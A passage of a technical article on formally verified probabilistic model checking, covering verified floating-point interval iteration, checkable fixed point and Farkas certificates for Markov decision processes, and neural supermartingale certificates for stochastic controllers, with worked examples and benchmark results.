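| Update | Exact lower value | Float in lower list | Exact upper value | Float in upper list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3333 | 0.333 | 0.6667 | 0.668 |
| 2 | 0.4444 | 0.443 | 0.5556 | 0.558 |
| 3 | 0.4815 | 0.480 | 0.5185 | 0.521 |
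| 6 | 0.4993 | 0.498 | 0.5007 | 0.503 |

The proof requires only that the floating-point values be on the correct side of the exact values, however far away they are.

### Why two lower bounds cannot be compared

Comparing lower bounds for two real numbers doesn't prove which number is larger, because a lower bound can be any distance below its number. Suppose a = 10 and b = 5, and the program stores the lower bounds 3 for a and 4 for b. Then 3 ≤ 4, although a is greater than b.

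Comparing an upper bound u for a with a lower bound l for b can prove something. If u ≤ l, then

a ≤ u ≤ l ≤ b,

and therefore a ≤ b. But if the test fails, b may still be the larger number. For example, 4 is an upper bound for 2 and 3 is a lower bound for 5. The test 4 ≤ 3 fails although 2 ≤ 5. A positive result is a proof, while a negative result leaves the question open.

Subtraction also has to combine upper and lower bounds. Subtracting a lower bound on y from an upper bound on x and rounding up gives an upper bound on x − y.

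The Bellman operator uses only the smallest value among the actions, and the minimum of two lower bounds is always a lower bound for the true minimum. Suppose two actions have true values 5 and 6, with lower bounds 4 and 3. The program takes 3, which is a valid lower bound for the true minimum of 5 even though it belongs to the worse action. The proof therefore covers the values but not the choice of action, so a policy taken from these choices would need its own check.

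### The final theorem

The final theorem combines all these steps into one statement about the LLVM program. For minimum probabilities, it assumes the following:

- The MDP is finite and has one target and one dead end, each of which leads only to itself.
- No policy can stay for ever in any other part of the model. *Formally Verified Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration*, an earlier draft of the paper, gives this condition in full.
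- The number of states fits into a 64-bit integer, with a small margin.
- The arrays in memory represent this MDP and do not overlap with the other inputs. For each transition probability, they hold one float at or below it and one at or above it.

Under these conditions, the program returns valid lower and upper bounds on the minimum reachability probability of every state. An analogous result holds for maximum probabilities.

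The user also supplies a precision ε and a maximum number of updates. The maximum guarantees that the program stops, and the bounds are valid whatever its value. If it is 0, the program returns its starting bounds, which are 0 and 1 for every state except the two ends.

The theorem does not guarantee that the bounds come close together. Kohlen and colleagues proved convergence for the real-number version, but that result does not carry over to the floats. The float 0 is a valid lower bound for every probability, so the real-number lists could be within ε of each other while the floats remain far apart.

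In the three-digit example, the bounds stop moving at 0.498 and 0.503. A user who asked for a precision of 0.001 would get this interval when the program reaches the maximum number of updates. Because the user can see how wide the interval is, the missing guarantee is much less dangerous than a false bound.

### Speed and memory

Experiments are needed to show whether the bounds usually come close enough. Kohlen and colleagues built the verified code into mcsta for the 49 tests mentioned earlier, and the bounds came within 10⁻⁶ of each other in every test. The models had between 10⁶ and 10⁸ states, and no run reached the limit of 10 million updates.

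The verified code took about as long as two unverified versions of interval iteration in mcsta, and no run reached the ten-minute limit. One unverified version is written in C# and rounds to nearest. The other is written in C and uses the directed rounding that Hartmanns introduced. The measurements cover only interval iteration. A complete run also includes building and preprocessing the model, which take the same time with all three versions.

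The verified and C# versions also needed the same number of updates on every instance except Haddad and Monmege's chain, where slow convergence gives rounding more influence. On average, the verified code and the C version used about 20% more memory than the C# version. Kohlen and colleagues suspect the extra memory comes from calling native code from a C# program, because the increase was almost the same for both native versions.

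These results show that a verified solver need not be slow, but its speed depends partly on the hardware. The verified code uses AVX-512 instructions, partly because a global rounding mode is awkward to handle in a proof. The artifact for Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) contains the proofs and the modified mcsta, and it requires a processor that supports these instructions.

### What remained unverified

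Verifying one component at a time lets users keep all of mcsta's features, whereas a verified model checker written from scratch would start with very few. But the verified code receives its input from unverified code. The table shows the state of the main stages in the version that Kohlen and colleagues tested.

| Stage | Status |
|---|---|
| Reading the model description | Unverified |
| Building the states and transitions | Unverified |
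| Finding the end components | Verified program available since 2024 |
| Merging the end components | Proof of the mathematics, unverified program |
| Converting fractions to floats | Unverified |
| Interval iteration | Verified program |

If an earlier stage produces an MDP that violates the theorem's conditions, the guarantee is lost. If the program failed to merge an end component, the bounds might never meet, but they would still be valid, because the soundness argument on real numbers works for any finite MDP. Merging the wrong states would be worse, because interval iteration would then return bounds that are correct for the merged model but not necessarily for the original.

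This second kind of fault is a realistic concern, since faults in merging end components are suspected of causing some of mcsta's wrong results described in the previous section. A verified iteration routine cannot correct such faults.

### Converting integers to floats

mcsta stores each transition probability as two 64-bit integers, a numerator and a denominator. The unverified code converts both integers to doubles and then divides them twice, once rounding down and once rounding up. In their published description, Kohlen and colleagues specify the rounding direction for the divisions but not for the conversion of the integers.

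A double has room for 53 binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, or about 9 × 10¹⁵. Above this limit, the conversion may have to round. Consider the probability

p = 2⁵² / (2⁵³ + 1) = 4,503,599,627,370,496 / 9,007,199,254,740,993,

which is slightly less than 1/2. The numerator has an exact double, but the denominator lies halfway between two doubles. Rounding to nearest, the usual default, turns it into 2⁵³. Both divisions then give exactly 1/2, whatever their rounding direction, and the supposed lower bound for p is too high.

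Suppose a state moves to the target with probability p and otherwise to the dead end. The solver would then report a lower bound of 0.5, although the true probability is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ smaller. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the stored floats lie on the correct sides of the transition probabilities, but the user would still get a false bound from a program whose main routine is verified.

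If both integers are at most 2⁵³, their conversion is exact and the two divisions give valid bounds. Probabilities such as 1/3 or 0.01 are therefore safe. A tool can produce larger integers when it multiplies the probabilities of several components that move at the same time. For example, multiplying three probabilities with six decimal places each can give a denominator of 10¹⁸, and the numerator may then need rounding.

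A simple repair for the lower bound is to round the numerator down and the denominator up, then divide with rounding down. For the upper bound, each rounding should be reversed. Alternatively, the program could reject integers above 2⁵³. Users could rely on either method only if it were part of the verified code, or at least of the tested code around it.

### Extending the verified part

In June 2025, Kohlen (2025) released proofs and code for merging end components when computing minimum probabilities, as part of the artifact to *A Fast and Verified Probabilistic Model Checking Pipeline*. For questions about minimum probabilities, this closes one of the gaps in the table. Merging for maximum probabilities is more complicated.

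Researchers have also begun to formalise other ways of solving these models. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (November 2026) formalises in Isabelle a method that replaces the paths through part of a model with direct transitions. In the slow chain, this replaces the loop at s and its two exits with two direct transitions, each with probability 1/2, so the answer no longer depends on how long the chain stays in s.

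## Certificates that a separate program can check

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer, and a separate checker uses it to test the answer. Nobody has to prove the solver correct, because a sound checker rejects any certificate for a false claim. Chatterjee and colleagues trace the term to a 2006 paper on recognising certain kinds of graph. They also report that competitions for logic solvers and software verifiers already use formally verified checkers.

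For example, a program that claims 8,051 is not prime can return the factors 83 and 97 as a certificate, and a checker only has to multiply them. How the program found them doesn't matter. The opposite claim, that a number is prime, needs a different kind of certificate. Similarly, upper bounds on reachability probabilities are easy to certify, while lower bounds are harder.

Besides being sound, a type of certificate should be complete, meaning that every true claim has a certificate that the checker accepts. Chatterjee and colleagues proved both properties for their fixed point certificates, which work for all finite MDPs, including those with end components.

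### Upper bounds from the Knaster–Tarski theorem

The certificate for an upper bound is an inductive list x. The checker applies the Bellman operator B once and accepts if B(x) ≤ x, where ≤ compares the lists state by state.

Such a list is a valid upper bound by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, because the true probabilities are the least fixed point of B. The proof of the theorem uses only the fact that B is monotone:

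1. For each state, let m be the greatest lower bound of its values in all inductive lists. If a is an inductive list, then m ≤ a, and therefore B(m) ≤ B(a) ≤ a.
2. So B(m) lies on or below every inductive list. Since m is the greatest list with this property, B(m) ≤ m, and m is itself inductive.
3. Applying B to both sides gives B(B(m)) ≤ B(m), so B(m) is inductive too. Hence m ≤ B(m), and m is a fixed point.
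4. Every fixed point is inductive and so lies on or above m. This makes m the least fixed point.

In the vehicle example, the list 0, 1/2, 1 for z (parked), s (moving) and t (collided) passes the test, as the first section showed. The list still passes if s has any value between 1/2 and 1. With 0.8, for example, braking gives 1/3 · 0.8 + 1/3 = 0.6, which is less than 0.8.

Some correct upper bounds fail, however. If z has the value 1/4 and the other two values stay at 1/2 and 1, all three are at or above the true probabilities, but the checker computes

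min {1/3 · 1/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 1, 1} = 7/12

for s and rejects the list because 7/12 is more than 1/2. A rejection therefore doesn't prove that a bound is false. The certificates are still complete, because the list of true probabilities is always inductive.

### Lower bounds need a distance to the target

Reversing the inequalities in the proof shows that a co-inductive list lies on or below the greatest fixed point of B. But the true probabilities are the least fixed point, so a co-inductive list can be too high. For example, suppose the certificate assigns the value 1 to state z, where the vehicle is parked. Because z leads only back to itself, one update returns 1 and the test succeeds, although the true probability of a collision from z is 0.

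Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by adding a ranking function to the certificate. It gives every state a rank r(s), which is a whole number or infinity and acts as an upper bound on a distance to the target. For minimum probabilities, the ranks of all non-target states must satisfy

r(s) ≥ 1 + max over actions a of (min over successors s′ of r(s′)).

If r(s) is finite, every action in state s must have at least one possible successor with a lower rank. Only targets can have rank 0. From a state with a finite rank, every policy therefore has some chance of moving closer to a target at each step, so the minimum probability of reaching a target is positive.

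For z, the condition is r(z) ≥ 1 + r(z), which no finite number satisfies. State s can have rank 1, because both braking and coasting may lead directly to t.

A certificate for lower bounds on minimum probabilities consists of the values x and the ranks r. The checker tests three conditions:

1. The ranks satisfy the inequality above.
2. No value goes down when B is applied to x.
3. Every non-target state with a positive value has a finite rank.

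The values 0, 1/2, 1 with the ranks ∞, 1, 0 meet all three conditions, which proves that the minimum collision probability from s is at least 1/2. The upper bound is also 1/2, so the minimum is exactly 1/2. If z has the value 1, the third condition fails.

To see why these conditions suffice, suppose some values are too high, and let d be the largest amount by which any value exceeds the true probability. Take a state s whose value is too high by d, and an action that achieves the true minimum there. By the second condition, the value of s is at most the average of its successors' values under this action, while the true probability of s equals the average of their true probabilities. The successors' values are therefore too high by at least d on average, and since none can be too high by more than d, all are too high by exactly d. One of these successors has a lower rank than s. Repeating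 the argument from that successor eventually leads to a target whose value is too high by d, which is impossible because a target's true probability is 1.

The checker needs only the list of possible transitions to test the ranks, not their probabilities. The ranks also don't have to be exact distances. In the example, a rank of 5 for s would pass.

### Maximum probabilities need a policy

An upper bound on the maximum probability again needs only an inductive list, with B now taking the largest average. A lower bound means that at least one policy achieves the claimed probability. This causes a new problem, because the values may depend on one policy and the ranks on another.

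The two-state loop from the section on interval iteration shows how a false claim could pass. State a leads to b, and b offers a choice between returning to a and leaving. Leaving reaches the target or a dead end with probability 1/2 each, so the maximum probability of reaching the target is 1/2 from both states. Suppose a certificate gives both states the value 1. Returning justifies this value for b, because a also has the value 1. Leaving justifies rank 1 for b, and then a can have rank 2. A checker that tested the values and the ranks separately would accept this certificate.

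The certificate can avoid this by including a policy. The checker tests the values and the ranks on the Markov chain that the policy produces, and the false claim fails whichever policy is chosen. If the policy always returns, each of the two states must have a lower rank than the other, so neither rank can be finite. If the policy leaves, the value of b can be at most 1/2.

Chatterjee and colleagues also give a version that omits the policy to save space. An action is increasing if the average value of its successors is at least the value of the state, and the checker uses only increasing actions for the ranks. For the false value 1, returning is the only increasing action in b, so the ranks must be infinite. For the true value 1/2, both actions are increasing, so leaving gives b the rank 1, a gets the rank 2, and the checker accepts.

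The table summarises the conditions for reachability. For both lower bounds, every non-target state with a positive value also needs a finite rank.

| Claim | Values after one update | Condition on finite ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the minimum | None goes up | No ranks needed |
| Upper bound on the maximum | None goes up | No ranks needed |
| Lower bound on the minimum | None goes down | Every action can lead to a lower rank |
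| Lower bound on the maximum | None goes down | Some increasing action can lead to a lower rank |

### Expected rewards

For expected rewards, both upper and lower bounds need ranks, because runs that never reach a target count as infinite.

Suppose t is the only target in the vehicle example and the parked vehicle in z earns no reward. The value 0 for z passes the one-step test as an upper bound, since 0 + 0 = 0, but the true expected reward is infinite. The certificate must therefore assign a finite rank to every state with a finite value. For the minimum expected reward, only decreasing actions count for these ranks. An action is decreasing if the state's reward plus the average value of the successors is at most the state's value.

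With lower bounds, the value infinity causes trouble. If both z and t count as targets and s has a reward of 1, the maximum expected reward from s is 3/2. An infinite value for s nevertheless passes the one-step test, because

1 + max {1/3 · 0 + 1/3 · ∞ + 1/3 · 0, 0} = ∞.

Each infinite value therefore needs evidence that runs can miss the target with positive probability. Chatterjee and colleagues use a different ranking function for this, roughly the distance to the states from which a run can avoid the target forever. The certificate doesn't list these states, which made the ranks hard to define. They give targets an infinite rank. For each action, the checker takes the lowest rank among the successors and adds 1 if the successors' ranks are not all equal. If the claim is about the maximum reward, the state's rank must be at least the smallest of these numbers over all actions. If it is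 about the minimum, the rank must be at least the largest.

With z and t as targets, braking in s leads either back to s or to one of two states with infinite rank. The condition for s becomes r(s) ≥ r(s) + 1, which only an infinite rank satisfies, so the checker rejects the infinite value. If t is the only target, z can have rank 0 and s rank 1. The checker then accepts that the maximum expected reward is infinite, which is true because half of the runs that always brake end in z.

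The Isabelle/HOL proofs cover the soundness of all these certificates. Chatterjee and colleagues had proved completeness for this last kind of rank only on paper. An error in that proof could at worst leave some true claims without a certificate.

### How solvers produce certificates

Exact policy iteration provides the values of a certificate with almost no extra work. It computes the true values as fractions. Applying B leaves these values unchanged, so the same list can be used for both upper and lower bounds. A backward search from the targets finds the ranks.

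Interval iteration also seems well suited to this, since in exact arithmetic its reachability bounds pass the one-step test after every update, but rounding often makes them fail. Suppose state u moves to the target with probability 1/3 and to a dead end otherwise. On a computer with three decimal digits, the first update gives u the value 0.333. A checker that uses exact fractions computes 1/3 and rejects 0.333 as an upper bound. With doubles, the error is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, but the test still fails.

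Directed rounding prevents such failures only if the transition probabilities are also rounded in the safe direction. When Chatterjee and colleagues ran interval iteration in Storm, the program first converted each probability to the nearest double. The nearest double to 1/3 is slightly less than 1/3. Multiplying it by the target's value of 1 needs no rounding, so the upper value of u is too low even if the processor rounds every operation up.

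To leave some room for such errors, Chatterjee and colleagues introduced smoothing. Instead of replacing x by B(x), each update moves only part of the way:

B_γ(x) = γ · x + (1−γ) · B(x), with γ at least 0 and less than 1.

A list that is inductive for B_γ is also inductive for B. Subtracting γ · x from both sides of B_γ(x) ≤ x leaves (1−γ) · B(x) ≤ (1−γ) · x, and dividing by 1−γ gives B(x) ≤ x. The same calculation works for co-inductive lists.

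For γ = 0.9, the upper value of u falls from 1 to about 0.933 and then slowly approaches 1/3. When the iteration stops, the value is still above 1/3 by far more than the rounding error, so it passes the test. However, smoothing slows convergence. Bringing the bounds for u within 10⁻⁶ of each other takes 132 updates with γ = 0.9, 5 with γ = 0.05, and one without smoothing.

The checker can avoid rounding errors by calculating with fractions. Every finite double is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so the checker can convert it exactly. It performs only one update, so the numerators and denominators don't keep growing as they would in value iteration.

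### Results on 447 benchmark instances

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and tested eight methods. Each run had 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory to produce upper and lower bounds with a relative difference of at most 10⁻⁶ in every state. The paper's artifact contains the Isabelle proofs, the verified checker, the modified version of Storm and the original log files.

The paper lists 366 benchmark instances from the standard collection and 71 additional ones, which makes 437, but reports results for 447. The published version has the same numbers. Hartmanns and colleagues, who compiled the benchmarks, confirm the 366 and describe two further sets of 47 and 36 instances that partly overlap. The results for every method add up to 447, so 71 is probably a misprint for 81.

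| Method | Valid certificate | Invalid certificate | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact policy iteration | 351 | 0 | 96 |
| Interval iteration, rounding to nearest | 171 | 225 | 51 |
| With directed rounding | 249 | 147 | 51 |
| With smoothing, γ = 0.8 | 303 | 77 | 67 |
| With smoothing, γ = 0.9 | 340 | 35 | 72 |
| With smoothing, γ = 0.95 | 335 | 33 | 79 |
| With directed rounding and smoothing, γ = 0.05 | 338 | 44 | 65 |
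| With directed rounding and smoothing, γ = 0.8 | 342 | 38 | 67 |

More than half of the certificates from ordinary interval iteration were invalid. An error in the last digit is enough for a rejection, so the rejected results were not necessarily badly wrong. Still, developers can't attach a checker to an existing floating-point solver and expect most answers to pass. Smoothing helped more than directed rounding. With both, even γ = 0.05 was enough, and Chatterjee and colleagues judged this combination the best version of interval iteration overall.

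Exact policy iteration and this combination often succeeded on different models. At least one of them produced a valid certificate for 396 of the 447 instances, or 89%. Policy iteration missed 45 of these, and interval iteration missed 58. The experiment also gave the standard benchmark collection its first formally certified reference results. Competitions between model checkers use such results to decide which answers are wrong.

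Exact policy iteration usually took at most twice as long with a certificate as it did without one. Interval iteration with directed rounding and smoothing typically took 1.5 to 4 times as long, partly because smoothing slows convergence. Models with up to 10⁵ states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than 10⁷ states usually reached the time limit.

Isabelle generated the verified checker as Standard ML code. The checker usually finished within a few seconds for models with up to about 10⁵ states and within 30 seconds for up to about 10⁶. It spent much of this time reading the model and the certificate from files, so a more compact file format could make it considerably faster. Exact policy iteration followed by the verified check took roughly twice as long as exact policy iteration alone, and some additional instances ran out of time or memory.

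The checks were already useful during development, when they helped Chatterjee and colleagues find and fix bugs in Storm's new code.

### Farkas certificates

Fixed point certificates had several predecessors. Hölzl's 2017 work in Isabelle included a verified theory of certificates, but only for upper bounds on maximum probabilities and lower bounds on minimum ones. In 2020, Funke, Jantsch and Baier introduced Farkas certificates, named after Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if a system of linear inequalities has no solution, a certain second system has one, and that solution proves that the first has none.

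A Farkas certificate supports a single claim about the starting state, such as "some policy keeps the collision probability at or below 1/2". For a claim of this kind, it assigns a non-negative number to each action, which one can read as the expected number of times a run takes that action. In the vehicle example, the certificate gives braking the number 3/2 and coasting 0. A run starts in s once and returns there after a third of all braking actions, so the numbers for the two actions must add up to at least 1 + 1/3 · 3/2 = 3/2, and they do. The collision probability is then at most

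1/3 · 3/2 + 1 · 0 = 1/2.

A fixed point certificate for the same claim has one value for each state and proves a bound for all of them. Farkas certificates can also help explain a result, because they lead to witnessing subsystems, which are parts of the model that satisfy the claim on their own. An engineer can use a small witnessing subsystem to see which states are responsible for a high probability of failure.

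According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the Farkas certificates from 2020 work only for MDPs without end components and have no verified checker. In his 2022 thesis, Jantsch proposed removing the restriction on end components by also certifying how the model splits into maximal end components. He also covered expected rewards, but only when runs reach the target with certainty. Fixed point certificates avoid both restrictions and need at most one ranking function to handle end components.

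### Long-run behaviour and games

Reachability can't express requirements such as "the server answers every request" or "the robot visits the factory again and again". These are ω-regular properties, which are conditions on infinite runs that a finite automaton can recognise. A system may have to meet several of them at once. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server that must serve every request with probability above 0.9 while keeping the probability of failure below 0.01.

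Their method certifies each stage of the usual solution procedure:

1. The solver combines the MDP with one automaton for each property, so that the current state also records the relevant past.
2. It finds the maximal end components and determines which combinations of properties a policy can satisfy by staying in each of them. Certificates support both results.
3. It merges each end component into one state and adds transitions to new target states that represent the satisfied properties.
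4. A generalised Farkas certificate proves that some policy reaches these targets with the required probabilities, or that no policy does.

The certificates in the second stage are essential because the solver might wrongly classify an end component as satisfying a property. The last certificate could then be valid for the merged model and still support a false claim about the original one. Baier, Chau and colleagues implemented the method on top of Storm, including the first implementation of certificates for maximal end components. These certificates could be useful for many other algorithms, since finding end components is a common preparatory step.

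In stochastic games, an opponent makes some of the choices. *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* (Baier, Cauquil and colleagues, 2026) is about games in which every state has a number, and the controller wins if the largest number that occurs infinitely often is even. In the paper's example, a robot has to maintain machines in a factory. The factory has the number 2 and a radiation area has the number 3, so the robot must keep returning to the factory and may enter the radiation area only finitely often.

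Their certificates combine two guarantees. The first is that the robot stays within a safe region with probability at least λ, whatever the opponent does. The second is that, as long as it stays there, it satisfies the long-run condition with probability 1. Together they prove that the robot wins with probability at least λ.

Such a certificate describes a large set of policies, so the controller can still choose among them while the system runs. Fixed point certificates have a similar property. If a list is inductive for the minimum probability, any policy that uses only actions whose average doesn't exceed the state's value keeps the probability within the bound. The vehicle has to brake in s if the value of s is 1/2, but it may also coast if the value is 1.

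The added flexibility limits completeness, which Baier, Cauquil and colleagues guarantee only for policies that are optimal from every state. For other policies, they search for certificates with a heuristic. Their software is a proof of concept, so this work is less mature than the research on reachability certificates.

### Verifying the solver or checking each answer

A verified solver needs a long proof once, and then its answers require no extra work. The verified interval iteration of Kohlen and colleagues handled models with 10⁶ to 10⁸ states about as fast as unverified code. Certificate generation usually slows down or fails at that size, though the experiments on the two methods used different benchmarks and measured different parts of the work. In the experiments reported in *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022), verified policy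 iteration with exact fractions was practical only for small problems.

A proof that a solver is correct applies to only one algorithm and one program. If developers add an optimisation, they have to extend the proof. A checker doesn't depend on the solver, so developers can change the algorithm, add heuristics or use a commercial linear-programming solver without proving anything new. They need new proofs only when they want to certify a new kind of property.

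Certificates can also catch errors that the proof of mcsta's iteration routine doesn't cover, such as faults in converting fractions to floats or in merging end components. The checker of Chatterjee and colleagues tests the values with exact fractions on the MDP before merging, so the certificate would fail if Storm merged the wrong states and produced a false bound.

The two approaches also fail in different ways. Verified interval iteration always returns valid bounds under the conditions of its theorem, though they may be too far apart to be useful. With certificates, a user may get no certified answer even if the solver's result is correct. The verified solver is therefore the better choice for analysing many large models with one established algorithm. Certificates are better suited to new or frequently changed solvers, and they work with neural networks, whose general correctness nobody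 knows how to prove.

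## Certificates learned or written by AI systems

A fixed point certificate lists one value for every state. A robot's position or a pendulum's speed can take any real value, so no list can cover all states. The certificate must then be a function, given by a formula or a neural network, and the checker must confirm an inequality at infinitely many states.

### Supermartingales and reach-avoid certificates

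The systems in this section move in steps, and the next state depends on the current state, the action the policy chooses there, and random noise. A supermartingale certificate is a function V on the states whose expected value does not rise from one step to the next. For a fixed policy, the inductive lists of the previous section have the same property.

A ranking supermartingale is a nonnegative function V of the system's state whose expected value falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at every step outside the target. From a starting state x₀, the system then reaches the target with probability 1, in at most V(x₀)/ε steps on average. Researchers first used such functions to prove that programs with random choices terminate. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues applied them to neural-network controllers in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*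 (2021).

Many tasks also have an unsafe region that the system must avoid on its way to the target. For these, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced reach-avoid supermartingales. To prove that the system succeeds with probability at least p, where p is below 1, a function V that is never negative must meet three conditions:

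1. V is at most 1 at every initial state.
2. V is at least 1/(1−p) at every unsafe state.
3. At every state outside the target where V is below 1/(1−p), one step lowers the expected value of V by at least ε.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, give a short proof that these conditions suffice:

1. Follow a run until it either enters the target or reaches a state where V is at least 1/(1−p). One of these happens with probability 1, because V cannot keep falling by ε on average without becoming negative.
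2. The expected value of V at that moment is at most its initial value, and therefore at most 1.
3. Let q be the probability that the run stops because V has reached 1/(1−p). Since V is never negative, its expected value is at least q/(1−p). Hence q ≤ 1−p.
4. All other runs end in the target, with a total probability of at least p. None of them has visited an unsafe state, because V would have been too high there.

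Like the ranks in the previous section, the number ε rules out false claims about states from which the system never reaches the target.

### A certificate that one line of algebra can check

Suppose the state is a number x, and each step halves it and then adds or subtracts 0.1 with equal chances. The system starts with |x| ≤ 0.5. The target is |x| ≤ 0.2, and states with |x| ≥ 1 are unsafe. For V = x², the expected value after one step is

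½ (x/2 + 0.1)² + ½ (x/2 − 0.1)² = x²/4 + 0.01.

V therefore falls by ¾x² − 0.01 on average. Subtracting 0.02 from this gives

¾x² − 0.03 = ¾ (x² − 0.04),

which is never negative when |x| ≥ 0.2. So V falls by at least 0.02 everywhere outside the target.

V is at most 0.25 at the start and at least 1 in the unsafe region. Multiplying V by 4 turns these bounds into 1 and 4, so 1/(1−p) = 4 and p = 0.75. The true probability is 1, because |x| never grows outside the target. The time bound is also loose, since it allows 12.5 steps on average from x = 0.5, while the true average is 2.

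A different certificate can prove more about the same system. For V = x⁴, the ratio of the unsafe to the initial values is 16, which gives p = 0.9375.

### Checking a neural network on a grid

For a neural network with hundreds of neurons, the expected value after one step usually has no short formula. Lechner and colleagues replace the algebra with finitely many tests on a grid of mesh τ, which means that every state lies within distance τ of some grid point.

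The method needs Lipschitz constants. A function has the Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be such constants for the certificate, the system's dynamics and the policy. At every grid point g, the verifier tests whether

expected V after one step from g < V(g) − τK, where K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

The margin τK covers the states between the grid points. Moving from a grid point g to a state within distance τ changes the policy's action by at most L_π · τ. The next state then changes by at most L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ, and V at the next state by at most L_V · L_f · (L_π + 1) · τ. V at the current state also changes by at most L_V · τ, and τK is the sum of these two bounds on the change in V.

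The example has no separate policy, so K is L_V · (1/2 + 1). Between −1 and 1, the slope of x² is at most 2, so L_V = 2 and K = 3. The smallest fall in V is 0.02, so τ must be below 0.02/3, or about 0.0067. The table compares three certificates for the example. The first, |x|, is a small neural network because it is the sum of two neurons that output max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0).

| Certificate | Proved probability | Mesh must be below | Grid points |
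|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute value of x | 50% | 0.067 | 12 |
| x² | 75% | 0.0067 | 120 |
| x⁴ | 93.75% | 0.00013 | 6,000 |

The better bounds need steeper functions, which need finer grids. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A grid with 120 points in each direction has 14,400 points in two dimensions and about 207 million in four.

The verifier also needs bounds on the network's output over a whole cell of the grid, for example to confirm that V is at most 1 everywhere in the initial region. Interval arithmetic computes these bounds one layer at a time. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.8, then 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.6, and a neuron that outputs max(2x − 1, 0) lies between 0 and 0.6. The bounds are valid but can be wider than the output's actual range. A network that computes max(x, 0) − max(x, 0) always outputs 0, but for x between 0.4 and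 0.6, interval arithmetic only shows that the output lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

Expected values need a similar treatment when the noise is continuous, because random samples would give only a statistical estimate. The verifier divides the noise into cells, bounds V from above in each, and averages these bounds according to the cells' probabilities. Suppose the example's noise is uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, and x = 0.4. With two noise cells, the next state lies between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.2 and 0.3. The bound for V = x² is then

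½ · 0.2² + ½ · 0.3² = 0.065.

Four cells lower the bound to about 0.054, and the true expected value is about 0.043. Badings and colleagues use 144 noise cells on most of their two-dimensional tasks.

### The learner–verifier loop

A neural certificate comes out of a loop between two programs:

1. The learner trains a network to satisfy the conditions at many individual states. It estimates each expected value from a few sampled successor states.
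2. The verifier runs the grid test and the interval bounds on the trained network.
3. If every test succeeds, the verifier accepts the certificate. Otherwise, the states that failed go into the training data, and the learner continues from there.
4. If the time runs out first, the answer is "unknown".

Soundness depends only on the verifier, so the learner can rely on samples and heuristics. A poor candidate certificate wastes time but cannot produce a false guarantee.

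A failed test does not always mean that the candidate is wrong. Suppose the target in the example is |x| ≤ 0.12 and the candidate is V = x². At x = 0.12, V correctly falls by 0.0008 on average, but the test fails because a mesh of 0.006 requires a fall of 0.018. A finer grid near this point solves the problem. If the target is |x| ≤ 0.1, however, V rises at x = 0.11 from 0.0121 to an expected 0.0130, and no grid can fix this. The verifier of Badings and colleagues refines the grid only around failing points, and returns counterexamples to the learner once it finds a violation that refinement cannot remove.

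The learner can also train the policy together with the certificate. The guarantee then covers the adjusted policy, which may differ from the one the user supplied.

### The first neural certificates

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on a simple two-dimensional system and on an inverted pendulum, which a controller has to keep upright despite noise. The loop found a valid ranking supermartingale after four rounds for the first system and two for the second. These certificates prove that each system reaches a region around its balance point with probability 1, but they don't bound the probability that it enters an unsafe region first.

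Žikelić and colleagues used the same two tasks and a third in which an agent must avoid obstacles. The highest probabilities they could prove within a three-hour limit were 93.3%, 92.1% and 90.4%. For comparison, they trained ranking supermartingales without regard to safety and then calculated what these proved about the unsafe region. This gave 83.4% and 47.9% on the first two tasks and nothing on the third.

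Another experiment started from policies with very little training. When the learner could change only the certificate, it failed on all three tasks. When it could also change the policy, it proved 96.7% on the two-dimensional system and 80.9% on obstacle avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. A poor policy may have no certificate, so training the certificate better cannot always help.

### Logarithms make high probabilities practical

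A failure rate of one in ten is far too high for most safety-critical systems, but stricter requirements make the grid test much harder. To prove 99.9999% in the example, V must rise from at most 1 at |x| = 0.5 to at least a million at |x| = 1, so its slope must be about 2 million somewhere, whatever its shape.

Badings and colleagues train the network to represent the logarithm of V instead. The logarithm only has to climb from 0 to 13.8, so a slope of about 28 is enough. The third condition becomes

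log of the expected value of exp(V) after one step ≤ V − ε,

where V now stands for the network's output. The exponential of such a function is an ordinary reach-avoid supermartingale, so the same proof applies.

This also gives a better grid test. For x⁴ in the example, replacing |x| by 0.1 wherever |x| is below 0.1 avoids the logarithm of zero. The logarithmic test then works with a mesh of about 0.01, roughly 80 times coarser than the ordinary test allows. In an example by Badings and colleagues with p = 0.9999, the mesh can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension.

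The second improvement tightens the bound on the networks' Lipschitz constants. The usual bound multiplies one constant per layer, without accounting for how the weights of successive layers combine. In the paper's example, raising the first input by 1 changes two hidden neurons by up to 4 and 1, and the output weights these neurons by 1 and 2. The usual method applies the larger weight to the whole change and gets 2 · (4 + 1) = 10. Applying each neuron's own weight gives 1 · 4 + 2 · 1 = 6. A further refinement, which uses the shape of the activation function, gives 4, the true constant.

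For each version, the table shows the highest probability it proved in at least eight of ten runs, each limited to 30 minutes. The baseline is the paper's own implementation of the 2022 method.

| Task | Baseline | Better Lipschitz bounds | Logarithms | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Linear system, harder layout | None | None | 99% | 99.9999% |
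| Pendulum | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

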